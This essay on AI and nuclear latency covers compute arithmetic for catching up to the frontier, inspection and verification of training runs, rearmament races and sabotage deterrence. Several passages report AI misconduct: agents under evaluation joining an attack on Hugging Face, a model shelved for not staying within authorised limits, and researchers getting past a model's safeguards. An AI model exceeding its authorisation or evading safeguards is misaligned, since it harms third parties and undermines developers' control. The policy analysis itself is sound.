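Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the training run actually achieves. Epoch's speculative 2025 estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second, and 40 per cent is a reasonable figure for utilization. With 100,000 chips, the run would take

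5 × 10²⁶ / (100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 12.6 million seconds

or about 146 days. A state with 10,000 of the same chips would need about four years.

But the state could wait for better methods. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, the slowest of the estimates discussed earlier, then after two years the state would need a ninth as much. The table shows how long its 10,000 chips would take in each case.

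| What the state trains with 10,000 H100s | Time |
|---|---|
| A model as good as Grok 4, with the methods of 2025 | About 4 years |
| The same, after two years of threefold yearly gains | About 163 days |
| The same, after two years of sixfold yearly gains | About 41 days |
| A frontier model two years later, if frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year | About 100 years |

The time in the last row is so long because the leader uses the better methods too, so they no longer help the state catch up. The leader also puts 25 times as much compute into its new model, so matching that run with the same 10,000 chips takes 25 times four years, or 100 years.

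The same assumptions show how far behind the state would be. Let the leader start with *k* times as many chips as the state. Let *G* be the yearly growth in the leader's effective compute, which combines more chips with better methods, and *g* the same for the state. After *t* years the state's lag, in years, is

(ln *k* + *t* × ln(*G* / *g*)) / ln *G*

If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, *G* is 15. A state that adds no chips gets only the threefold gain from methods. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it starts about ten months behind and falls about seven months further behind each year. After two years it is about two years behind, and after five years nearly four. It still improves every year, so it eventually passes any fixed threshold the leader has passed.

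The result depends heavily on whether the state keeps buying chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the state's computing power grew at that rate, it would fall only about three months further behind each year. If its computing power grew as fast as the leader's, it would stay ten months behind.

An estimate for China gives a rough check on the formula. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026), an article on a financial news site, cites an analysis by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The institute found that a roughly 16-fold American advantage in training compute would imply a lead of 13 months. The formula gives just over 12 months, assuming equal growth on both sides. The institute thinks that Chinese developers recover about half of the lead by distilling American models.

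These sums omit the closed models released in 2026, for which no public estimates of training compute exist, so the latest frontier models may be much further out of reach than Grok 4. The sums also cover only the final training run, not the experiments that come before it or the staff who design them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the largest developers use for research as well as for training and inference. A state with just enough chips for one run would have none left for research.

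These estimates may also be too pessimistic, because a state does not have to copy xAI's methods. Moonshot used one eighty-sixth as much compute for Kimi K2.5, an amount that 10,000 H100s could supply in 17 days. Few countries have a team as good as Moonshot's, but a lack of skill would then hold them back more than a lack of chips.

Japan's Noetra cluster will be larger than the one in the example. If each of its roughly 27,500 Rubin chips does the work of four H100s, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 133 days. But Noetra's first major model is not due until about three years after Grok 4.

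The leaders may not be able to sustain fivefold growth for long. According to Epoch AI, most AI computing power probably still goes to other users, so the top developers can grow faster than the world's supply by taking a larger share of it. Once they have most of it, they can grow only as fast as the supply does. A state whose computing power grew at the same rate would then stop falling further behind.

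### Whether the gap eventually closes

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will fade because each increase in compute improves a model by less than the one before. They expect models trained on small budgets to approach the performance of the best ones, even if some companies go on increasing their compute exponentially faster than everyone else.

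*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group at MIT, shows that this depends on how one measures performance. It proves that if the measure has a maximum, such as 100 per cent on an exam, the gap always shrinks to nothing in the long run, because the leader runs out of room to improve while the follower keeps improving. On a measure with no maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap usually lasts and may keep growing. The exceptions are measures that rise more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

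Two models can score nearly the same on one measure and very differently on another. Suppose one gets 99.9 per cent of individual steps right and the other 99 per cent. They are less than a percentage point apart on a test of single steps. But if a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, the better model succeeds about 90 per cent of the time and the other about 37 per cent. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under a standard scaling law, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute.

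These proofs concern the very long run and give no date by which the gap would close. They are more useful as a warning about statistics, since charts of the same models will tend to show countries converging if they plot exam scores and diverging if they plot task lengths.

### Which kind of threshold matters

Whether a fixed or a moving threshold matters more depends on what a state or a criminal wants to do with AI.

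Biological misuse is the clearest case of a fixed threshold. People do not become harder to infect when the leading AI models improve. Better models might help develop vaccines and treatments, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model would easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Some specialised tools also need very little compute. By their figures, the protein-prediction program AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which a single H100 could do in three days at the utilization assumed above. An attacker would still have to make and spread the agent.

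In cyberattacks the threshold depends on the target. An old hospital scanner that never receives updates will be vulnerable to any model above a fixed level of capability. The level needed to attack a browser will keep rising if its maker searches it for flaws with the newest models. Pilz and colleagues hope that large developers will use their lead to find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. That would help the best-defended organisations most. A ransomware gang can look for a neglected target, but a spy agency trying to enter a rival's most secure network will probably need a model close to the frontier.

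Economic power involves both kinds. A model that can process invoices will still do so when a better one comes out, so a country can get many of the benefits of AI from older models. But the profits from selling AI go mostly to the leaders. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, although the best Chinese models are only months behind. Lower prices and free releases explain part of the difference, but being even slightly behind clearly puts a seller in a poor position. Leaders can also keep customers by building their models into products people already use, even if competitors later catch up.

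Military advantage depends mostly on moving thresholds, because it requires being better than the enemy. Pilz and colleagues make this point about stock trading and lawsuits, where a small lead can decide who wins, and it applies at least as well to war. However, the threshold depends on the particular rival and is not always at the frontier. A country whose only likely enemy has equally old models may be quite safe with its own. But one that faces the United States or China would need models near the frontier and enough chips to run many copies of them.

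If most states stay far from the frontier, the comparison with nuclear latency is weaker. A state's first nuclear bomb would be a serious problem even for a much stronger country, but in most respects a model two years behind the frontier would not. The exceptions are abilities that become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, however far the frontier has moved, such as designing a pathogen or attacking poorly maintained computers. Many other states and some criminals would have these abilities too.

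### The reply that states can download a model

A state can download an open-weight model instead of training its own, which is the obvious objection to this view. Pilz and colleagues themselves list the release of weights and theft as ways around the cost of training. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four to seven months, so a country that has never trained a model may be closer to the frontier than the hypothetical state with 10,000 chips.

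This reply is strong, and nearly decisive for fixed thresholds. It is weaker for moving ones, because the state then depends on new releases from companies that are mostly Chinese, and those companies also need chips. ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10 percentage points of China's rented computing power that the new American rule stops, China's computing power for frontier work will be a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. The delay in capability would probably be shorter, since Chinese developers can still learn from American models, but every country that relies on downloading Chinese models would share some of it.

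Downloading a model also doesn't increase the number of copies a country can run. A state with 10,000 H100s could run about one copy of a model for every 500 that Google could run with the chips it owned at the end of 2025.

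## Whether AI has a visible step at which a state can stop

A country that wants a nuclear bomb has to make fissile material or take it out of civilian use, and inspectors can look for both. Japan can therefore leave its plutonium in storage, let the IAEA count it, and show its neighbours every year that it has gone no further. The nuclear record would apply to AI only if AI development had a similar step that inspectors could check. Without one, a government could hold back from a dangerous capability and have no way to prove it.

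### What inspectors look for

The IAEA plans its inspections around two estimates, which it explains in its 2022 safeguards glossary. One is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the agency cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. The figures used earlier, 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235, are significant quantities. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, the significant quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

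The other estimate is conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb.

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, or unused MOX fuel | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 3–12 months |

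These figures are cautious because they assume that the state has already built the workshops, practised on substitute metals, and made and tested every non-nuclear part of the weapon.

An earlier IAEA glossary defines detection time as the longest time a diversion of material may go undiscovered. The agency uses conversion times to set this limit, so it needs to check a vault of plutonium metal far more often than a pool of used fuel. The MOX fuel Japan received in 2025 falls between the two, with an estimated conversion time of one to three weeks.

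A state could also take material gradually, so inspectors compare the accounts over a whole period as well as looking for a sudden loss. They also have to allow for the possibility that an operator might replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another plant until the inspectors leave.

The significant quantity is partly a political number. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that people often mistake it for the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money.

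The line at 20 per cent enrichment is also a convention. Enriching uranium to just below it takes almost nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The line is still useful because inspectors can measure enrichment precisely and governments know what crossing it means. An AI threshold could be just as artificial and still work, provided somebody could measure whether a state had crossed it.

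### When the work goes out of sight

Safeguards become much less useful once a state has its fissile material and starts work on the weapon. Allison and Herzog write that weaponization can take place in small laboratories or scattered facilities, whereas making fissile material usually requires large plants or gives off emissions that outsiders can detect. By then the IAEA has few options. Levite and Dalton write that it can report its findings to its board and complain if the state refuses access, but it depends heavily on the state's cooperation.

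Even a nuclear test, the most conspicuous act, is a poor sign of when a country becomes nuclear-armed. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert before it had produced any highly enriched uranium. Under pressure from both, South Africa held no test, but it later built a handful of weapons in secret. India exploded a device in 1974 but probably did not start making weapon components until at least the 1980s. Brazil prepared two test shafts but never used them.

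Allison and Herzog fear that AI will make nuclear work easier to hide, for example by replacing some of the experts a programme would otherwise have to recruit. They describe the contest with a simple index,

*RAI*(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

where *P* is a state's ability to hide a programme and *D* is everyone else's ability to find it. They start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, because most experts think the detectors are ahead. In their simulations *P* climbs steadily with commercial technology, while *D* jumps after a crisis, as it did when inspectors gained new powers following the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. The numbers are illustrative and predict nothing about when hiding might become easier than finding. But the visible step in the nuclear case is partly a product of current technology, and it could become less visible.

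### Why states let inspectors in

Klyman and Piliero argue against the nuclear comparison partly on the grounds that the line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology is fairly clear. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), find that the line is not clear at all, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and much of the early work is identical. They attribute the success of nuclear inspections to something other than a clear line.

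The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 technologies on two properties to find out why governments manage to limit some weapons and not others. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how countries develop it, where they put it and how fast they could convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If they use it everywhere, an inspector checking one weapon may learn about many others, along with commercial secrets.

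| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection or none |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, so the NPT needed intrusive inspections. States could accept them because inspecting a reprocessing plant reveals very little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials complained that Soviet inspectors might steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but they did not worry that inspections would expose their defences. They also thought the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack if it could check that West Germany was not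 building a bomb.

Space weapons became harder to distinguish from other spacecraft over time. In the 1960s American intelligence could identify the purpose of most Soviet satellites, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both countries' armed forces relied heavily on satellites. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to have the American Space Shuttle counted as an anti-satellite weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on such weapons, and that inspections might reveal too much. Three rounds of talks failed, although the two countries agreed on missiles.

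Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone. Inspectors would have to look inside an AI system to tell whether it had a military purpose, and governments will refuse to let them because similar systems will run so much else.

The prediction is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. Only five of their cases fall in the dead zone, and one of those, biotechnology, did produce a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. They count it in their favour because nobody can properly verify it. They also treat AI as a single technology, although a large training run and a finished piece of software present very different problems for an inspector. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies their framework to training and puts large clusters somewhere in between. Outsiders can find these clusters because thousands of chips need buildings, power and cooling. But one cluster may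 serve customers, spies and soldiers in the same week, and a rival could learn from its records how quickly the country can mobilise computing power.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that counting and capping suits weapons but not AI, a general-purpose technology over which countries compete through computing power, chip factories and talent. This is a good reason to doubt that a treaty could cap AI capability. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a treaty could count chips, since the institute itself names computing power and chip factories as part of the competition.

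### Four acts that might serve

If Vaynman and Volpe are right about centrifuges, a visible stopping point for AI requires an act that outsiders can observe, that gives them some evidence about danger, and that leaves time to turn back. It does not require a perfectly clear line between peaceful and military use. The table compares four candidate acts with the production of bomb-grade material.

| Act | Does it separate harmless from harmful capability? | Can outsiders see it? | Can anyone undo it? |
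|---|---|---|---|
| Making bomb-grade material | Mostly | Yes, with access to the plant | Yes, by diluting or exporting the material |
| A large training run | Poorly | Often | Yes, until copies leave the building |
| Publishing the weights | No, but it changes who has the capability | Yes | No |
| Removing safeguards | Better than the other AI acts | Rarely | Only on machines the owner controls |
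| Large-scale deployment | Poorly | The data centres, but not what they are doing | Yes, though the damage may remain |

A large training run most resembles enrichment, because it is expensive and takes place in a known building over weeks or months. But it is a weak stopping point, because the same run teaches a model both to write software and to find flaws in it. A developer may not know which dangerous abilities the model has until it tests for them, and later training can add more. Z.ai said it produced GLM-5.3 without training a new base model, so an inspector who had watched only for giant runs would have missed the later training that produced it.

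Publication is the easiest step to see, because a company that releases a model wants people to find it. A company can also stop before publishing, as Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 showed. But publishing a model gives the capability to others, so it is more like exporting centrifuges than building a bomb. A government that wants a model for its own army or spies has no reason to publish it, and a theft or quiet transfer to an ally might go unnoticed.

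Removing a model's safeguards comes closest to weaponization. It turns a system that refuses to help with an attack into one that will help. Like weaponization, it needs little equipment and is easy to hide. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their simulated tests without any large facility. There are also legitimate reasons to remove safeguards. A security team may need a model that will write a working attack to test its own defences, and The Next Web reports that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber filters switched off. A government might also train its own model without ever adding safeguards, so their absence would show very little about the government's intentions.

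Deployment matters most for economic and military power, which depend on running many copies of a model. Satellites can detect the data centres, but the same chips can switch from processing tax returns to planning an air campaign within a day. A sudden withdrawal of chips from commercial customers might give some warning, as the requisitioning of trains once did. Searching software for flaws needs only a few servers, so it would produce no such sign.

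None of the four gives outsiders something dangerous they can measure before anyone uses it, as a store of plutonium does for the IAEA. Governments could instead combine several weaker signs, as Levite and Dalton suggest for ambiguous nuclear programmes. They ask whether the scale of an activity fits its stated purpose, whether separate activities together provide a route to a weapon, and whether the programme has the ordinary features of a civilian one, such as safety and liability arrangements. An AI laboratory that collected large amounts of data on attacking power grids but had no power companies among its customers would also look suspicious. But this approach requires good intelligence, and analysts who already distrust a country will tend to see a pattern.

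Vaynman and Volpe propose that governments agree on behaviour instead, for example by promising not to attack hospitals with AI, whatever models they possess. Outsiders could then look for attacks without inspecting anyone's systems. They admit that governments could respond only after the damage was done.

### Companies that held back

The nearest thing to restraint in AI so far has come from companies. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders. On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Two days later OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests to selected organisations, with ordinary paying customers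 to follow.

Unlike Japan, Anthropic and OpenAI had already built what they were withholding. A closer nuclear comparison is a state that has finished its weapons and keeps them locked away. Astra's case is stranger because OpenAI was offering the public the same model, with filters to block its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI's restraint therefore depended on those filters working every time.

A finished model can also cause harm before it reaches any customer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the July attack on Hugging Face while OpenAI was running them in a cyber evaluation. Plutonium in a vault does nothing comparable, but keeping a dangerous model in-house is safe only if the developer can control it there.

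Outsiders can easily see when a company releases a model, but they often have to take its word for what it has not released. In late September, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The public learned of this from a newspaper, whereas Japan's neighbours can find out how much plutonium it has without relying on a leak.

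*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that the leading laboratories can now change global security faster than governments can design rules for them. A laboratory can also choose to hold back, but its restraint does not bind its competitors. Anthropic, for example, could not stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3. A government can restrain companies in its own territory, as the United States did with its export order in June, but governments that promised each other to do this would still need a way to check that each was keeping its promise.

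### Watching the training runs

Most proposals for checking such a promise focus on training, because it takes so much equipment. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, outlines a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and would ban undeclared ones. Laboratories and data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify. A jointly run office would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if it found discrepancies. Chips might eventually use cryptography to prove how much computation they had done without revealing what it was.

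The agreement would give warning but would not stop either side from developing AI. Daley thinks governments might want such an agreement if neither expected a short lead to become permanent. If one did, the leader would have a strong reason to keep its progress secret, and better monitoring technology would not change that.

Secrecy would make verification difficult even if countries acted in good faith. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might also be spies. The two sides settled for a treaty that did not ban underground tests. Daley expects the same argument over AI to escalate. A country that fears spying gives inspectors less data, which raises doubts about cheating and leads opponents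 of the agreement to demand more intrusive inspections. AI makes this worse because it can extract secrets from records that once looked harmless. Daley wants monitoring systems that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what they collected. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six limited tasks, but this falls far short of protecting a national laboratory against a foreign intelligence service.

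The monitors would also have to act faster than nuclear inspectors. A state would need weeks or months to turn fuel rods into bomb parts, but once AI training ends, somebody could send a 160-gigabyte model over a ten-gigabit connection in about two minutes. Daley warns that discovering a forbidden run after the model has been copied provides information but no warning. Monitors would therefore need to catch the run during training, which seems possible for a 100-day run if they know where the chips are.

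Monitors may not know when a developer crosses a compute threshold. One threshold in China's draft export rules is 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the same assumptions about chip speed and utilisation as before, a hidden cluster would need about 29,000 H100s to reach it in 100 days. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is more than twenty times as large. A developer could also split one run among several companies or countries, and monitors would have to recognise that the parts belonged together.

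Better training methods would shrink the cluster further. This table assumes that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling.

| To match, in 100 days, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today | Training compute | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
| After two years of threefold yearly gains | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,300 | 4.6 megawatts |
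| After two years of sixfold yearly gains | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 800 | 1.1 megawatts |

A new site that draws 41 megawatts is hard to disguise, but one that draws a megawatt or two could pass for an ordinary business. Both of the later runs would also fall well below the threshold, so a developer could carry them out openly without declaring anything. Daley adds that some models gain new abilities by using more computation on each answer, which a limit on training would not cover.

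These problems are less serious if the United States and China only want warning of each other's most advanced models. The leaders use efficiency gains to train better models, so their largest runs should stay large, and the threshold can rise with them. Keeping a fixed capability from spreading would instead require lowering the threshold every year, and, as Moore points out about plutonium, a lower limit means more inspections. If threefold yearly gains continued for five years, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³. Around 120 H100s could complete a training run of that size in 100 days, so inspectors would have to visit universities too.

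## Whether many near-threshold states can coexist stably

As Wohlstetter argued, inspections are useful only if they leave other countries time to respond. In 1946 a group of American advisers proposed to guarantee that time by putting the same kinds of dangerous nuclear plants in several countries. Strategists have argued ever since about whether countries that could all arm quickly would restrain each other or race to build weapons.

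### The same plants in several countries

Early in 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, chaired the group, which included Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's bomb material and the plants that made it. Countries and companies could run safer reactors under licence.

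Because no country would be allowed to do dangerous work itself, inspectors could prove a violation just by finding such work, without having to guess at the government's motives. The NPT's negotiators later gave up this advantage by letting members own enrichment and reprocessing plants.

The Authority could not have defended a plant against the government of the country it stood in, and the consultants thought a UN guard would be little more than a token. They relied instead on distributing similar plants and stockpiles among several countries. A government that seized those on its own soil would then gain little, because the others could seize theirs. The closing section of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* describes a seizure as a "clear signal of warlike intent".

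The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have deliberately turned several countries into near-nuclear states, and countries without a nuclear plant would still have depended on those that had one. The plan was never tried. A revised version, the Baruch Plan, failed at the UN, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

### Deterrence without weapons

*Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) describes a similar idea from *The Abolition*, a 1984 book by the American writer and disarmament campaigner Jonathan Schell. Schell wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without first founding a world government. Since nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build them, he reasoned, a country that broke the ban would soon face other countries' new arsenals and gain nothing. In his words, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". His proposed treaty would let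 countries stay ready to rearm, up to a defined limit, and keep defences against the small, untested force that a cheat could put together.

The British scientist Solly Zuckerman attacked Schell's book in The New York Review of Books, complaining that its answer left the world living under nuclear deterrence. A reader replied in a letter to the magazine that Zuckerman had ignored the main point, that nuclear weapons could deter even if none existed. Both were right. Schell kept deterrence but hoped to make it much less frightening, because a government without missiles cannot launch one by mistake.

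The strategist Michael Mazarr developed a more cautious version, beginning with *Virtual nuclear arsenals* (Mazarr, 1995). In a book he edited two years later, he suggested that nuclear powers take their weapons apart but keep the missiles, guidance sets, warheads and fissile material, so that they could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. These countries would be much closer to a usable weapon than Japan is.

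The United States already applies part of this logic, though it has never relied on potential weapons alone. Since the 1990s it has cut the number of warheads it deploys while holding others in reserve in case relations with Russia or another power get worse. Ford, who defended this approach as an official in George W. Bush's administration, adds that a factory able to make new warheads can replace some of the reserve.

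Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought that nuclear weapons made war less likely, argued that only the weapons themselves could deter an attack, not the factories that could build them. He worried that an aggressor might seize a city such as Hamburg before its enemies had rebuilt their weapons. Once they had, they would have to decide whether the city was worth a nuclear war.

### Schelling's race to rearm

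The economist Thomas Schelling made a more basic objection in 1962. *Fewer Nukes Could Make the World Less Safe* (2016), a blog post, quotes his remark that only "universal brain surgery" could remove the memory of how to build the weapons. Countries that disarmed would therefore keep the potential for destruction, and a treaty would make war less likely only if it reduced the incentives to fight.

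Schelling returned to the problem in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), when disarmament was again popular. He compared a country that can build nuclear weapons to Switzerland, which he said did not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. He wrote that knowing whether a country "has" the bomb requires a schedule of how many weapons it could have by what date.

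He worried mainly about what would happen to those schedules in a major war. No country had nuclear weapons in 1939, yet the United States invented, built and used them before the war was over. In a disarmed world, each government would have to assume that the others would start rebuilding as soon as war seemed likely, so it would start too. The first to finish might bomb its enemies' nuclear laboratories and demand surrender, or threaten to attack unless they let its inspectors in to dismantle their programmes. He concluded that every crisis would be a nuclear crisis, and that the world was safer with some nuclear weapons than with none.

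Ford compares this danger to the summer of 1914. German generals planned to win important battles before Russia's larger army was ready, so when one power mobilised, the others were under strong pressure to follow quickly. Countries with disassembled nuclear weapons might feel the same pressure to reassemble them.

### Why the race might not happen

Mazarr thought it highly unlikely that countries would plan to fire their weapons as they reassembled them. Ford doubts that a stated policy would hold back a government that was losing a war and briefly had the only nuclear weapons. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, expected the first rebuilt weapons to steady the situation, provided that each side also had some it could rebuild after an attack. Ford points out that if a few ready weapons make a crisis calmer, this is an argument for not giving them up.

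Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, argues that Schelling exaggerates what a handful of bombs can do. Nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but wars end when armies face defeat. In the American Civil War, for example, the South lost Atlanta and its capital but fought on until the North had surrounded its armies. Bollfrass adds that the great powers would not have disarmed unless their relations had improved and they had agreed on how to punish cheats. A country that saw its rival rearming would therefore be less frightened than Schelling supposes.

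The point about armies is only partly convincing, because a few bombs could destroy a rival's nuclear laboratories even if they could not stop its tanks. The point about better relations is good, but it applies only to countries that have disarmed by agreement. Countries that come close to a weapon because technology has spread have not settled their quarrels first, and AI capability is spreading in the same way.

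Schelling himself suggested a possible solution, in which countries in a crisis might quickly agree that each could build a small arsenal under the inspections they already had for disarmament. He said only that this "might, just might" work.

Ford also points out that a weak country afraid of a neighbour's conventional forces might want the bomb even if it knew the neighbour would build one too. North Korea, for example, might still prefer to have nuclear weapons if its rivals threatened to match it weapon for weapon. Both sides tend to neglect this problem and mostly assume that a country would rearm to gain an advantage over other potential nuclear powers.

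### A race between two states

Acton (2016), in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, asks when countries without assembled weapons would have little reason to rearm out of fear that an adversary might do so. Part of the answer is arithmetic. Suppose state A secretly starts building and needs *T*ₐ months. State B notices after *d* months, starts at once and needs *T*ᵦ months. A finishes after *T*ₐ months and B after *d* + *T*ᵦ, so

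A's lead = *d* + *T*ᵦ − *T*ₐ

| Case | A needs | B needs | B notices after | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speed, early warning | 6 months | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Equal speed, no warning until A finishes | 5 months | 5 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| B slower, early warning | 6 months | 12 months | 1 month | 7 months |
| B faster, early warning | 12 months | 6 months | 1 month | B finishes 5 months first |

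When both states build equally fast, their building times cancel and A's lead is the time B took to notice. Slowing both states would not shorten that lead, but it would give other governments longer to intervene. Those governments have five months between the warning and A's first weapon in the first row, and none in the second.

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan was meant to make the lead as short as possible. Similar plants in each country would have kept building times close together, and an open seizure would have reduced *d* to nearly zero.

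*d* also includes the time B's leaders take to believe the warning and act on it. Ford cites the weapons inspector David Kay, who noticed that governments often avoid finding violations because they dread having to respond. Allied inspectors, for example, ignored German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War. If B's leaders hesitated for three months in the first case, A's lead would grow from one month to four.

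A different danger arises when one state can build a weapon faster than another. A state that needs twelve months can finish before a rival that needs six only if it works unnoticed for more than six months. *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*, an essay on Ford's New Paradigms Forum website, argues that a country that expects to be slower has reason to start sooner in a crisis. It also has reason to hide its work, and a rival that knows this will be suspicious even when the slower country is doing nothing.

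Adding more states makes all this harder to manage. Schelling expected between ten and sixteen countries to keep plans for rapid rearmament. Ten countries form 45 pairs and sixteen form 120, each with its own difference in speed and its own chance of a mistake. If B starts building because of A, C may start because of B. Brad Roberts, another contributor to Mazarr's book, called this "wildfire" proliferation. The prospect of many nuclear-armed rivals might discourage A from starting, but it could also make B hesitate to respond if A did. Peter Wilson, also writing in Mazarr's book, wondered whether any American president would restart production if that would set off a dozen other programmes.

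### What makes a lead decisive

A lead matters only if A can use it to stop B from catching up or to make B give in. That depends first on whether B's means of rearming can survive an attack. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz think countries could protect them in deep tunnels. Ford replies that every part of the system has to survive, including the stores of fissile material, the assembly plant, the missiles and the communications between them. If each of five essential parts had an 80 per cent chance of surviving an attack, all five would survive only about a third of the time. An armed submarine at sea is safer because an enemy has to find and destroy the submarine itself.

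The size of A's first arsenal matters too. If A could build one bomb a month after its first, a one-month lead would give it one or two bombs, and a five-month lead five or six. That might be enough to wreck a few known laboratories but not a well-hidden programme. Herman Kahn, a Cold War nuclear strategist, thought a few bombs would matter much less if the other side had kept its arsenal. Ten secret weapons are a small problem for a country with a thousand of its own but possibly a very large one for a country with none.

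B's missile defences could block A's first few missiles while B caught up, but A's defences could block B's response and prolong a short lead. Keith Payne, an American strategist who favours defences, admits that unequal defences would make an agreement harder to reach.

A lead in AI might also increase over time because an AI system that is good at research can help build its successor, whereas a nuclear bomb does not help its owner make the next one. Suppose a state's rate of AI progress doubled every month once it had such a system. A state with a one-month lead would then progress twice as fast as its rival, and a state with a five-month lead 32 times as fast. If the doubling took six months, a state with a five-month lead would progress less than twice as fast. A five-month lead could therefore be overwhelming or fairly unimportant, and rivals who disagreed about how much it mattered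 would also disagree about whether they had to act.

### What the nuclear record tests

Nearly all the near-nuclear states of the last eighty years have existed alongside large nuclear arsenals. If Japan built a bomb tomorrow, it would have no monopoly and China would still have a far larger force, so neither would have a decisive lead to race for. Schelling's disarmed world would have no such arsenals, and this difference may explain much of the calm among near-nuclear states.

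India and Pakistan in the 1990s, with weapon components but no open arsenals, come closest to a real test of whether near-threshold states can coexist stably. James Woolsey, then head of the CIA, told Congress in 1993 that there was little difference between having assembled weapons and being able to assemble them within days. During a serious crisis over Kashmir in 1990, neither country attacked the other's nuclear sites. They had agreed not to in 1988, and they still exchange lists of those sites every year.

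This is encouraging for Schell and Mazarr, but the arrangement did not last. India tested nuclear weapons on 11 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 May. Pakistan responded as quickly as Schell would have predicted, but the prospect of that response had not stopped India. Each country could also have matched the other within days or weeks, so neither could expect much of a lead.

### Deterring AI projects by sabotage

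*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies deterrence to AI. It predicts that rival great powers will stop each other from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. A state that built it first might dominate the others, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone, so its rivals would disable the project before it was finished. A sensible government would expect this and not try. The paper calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

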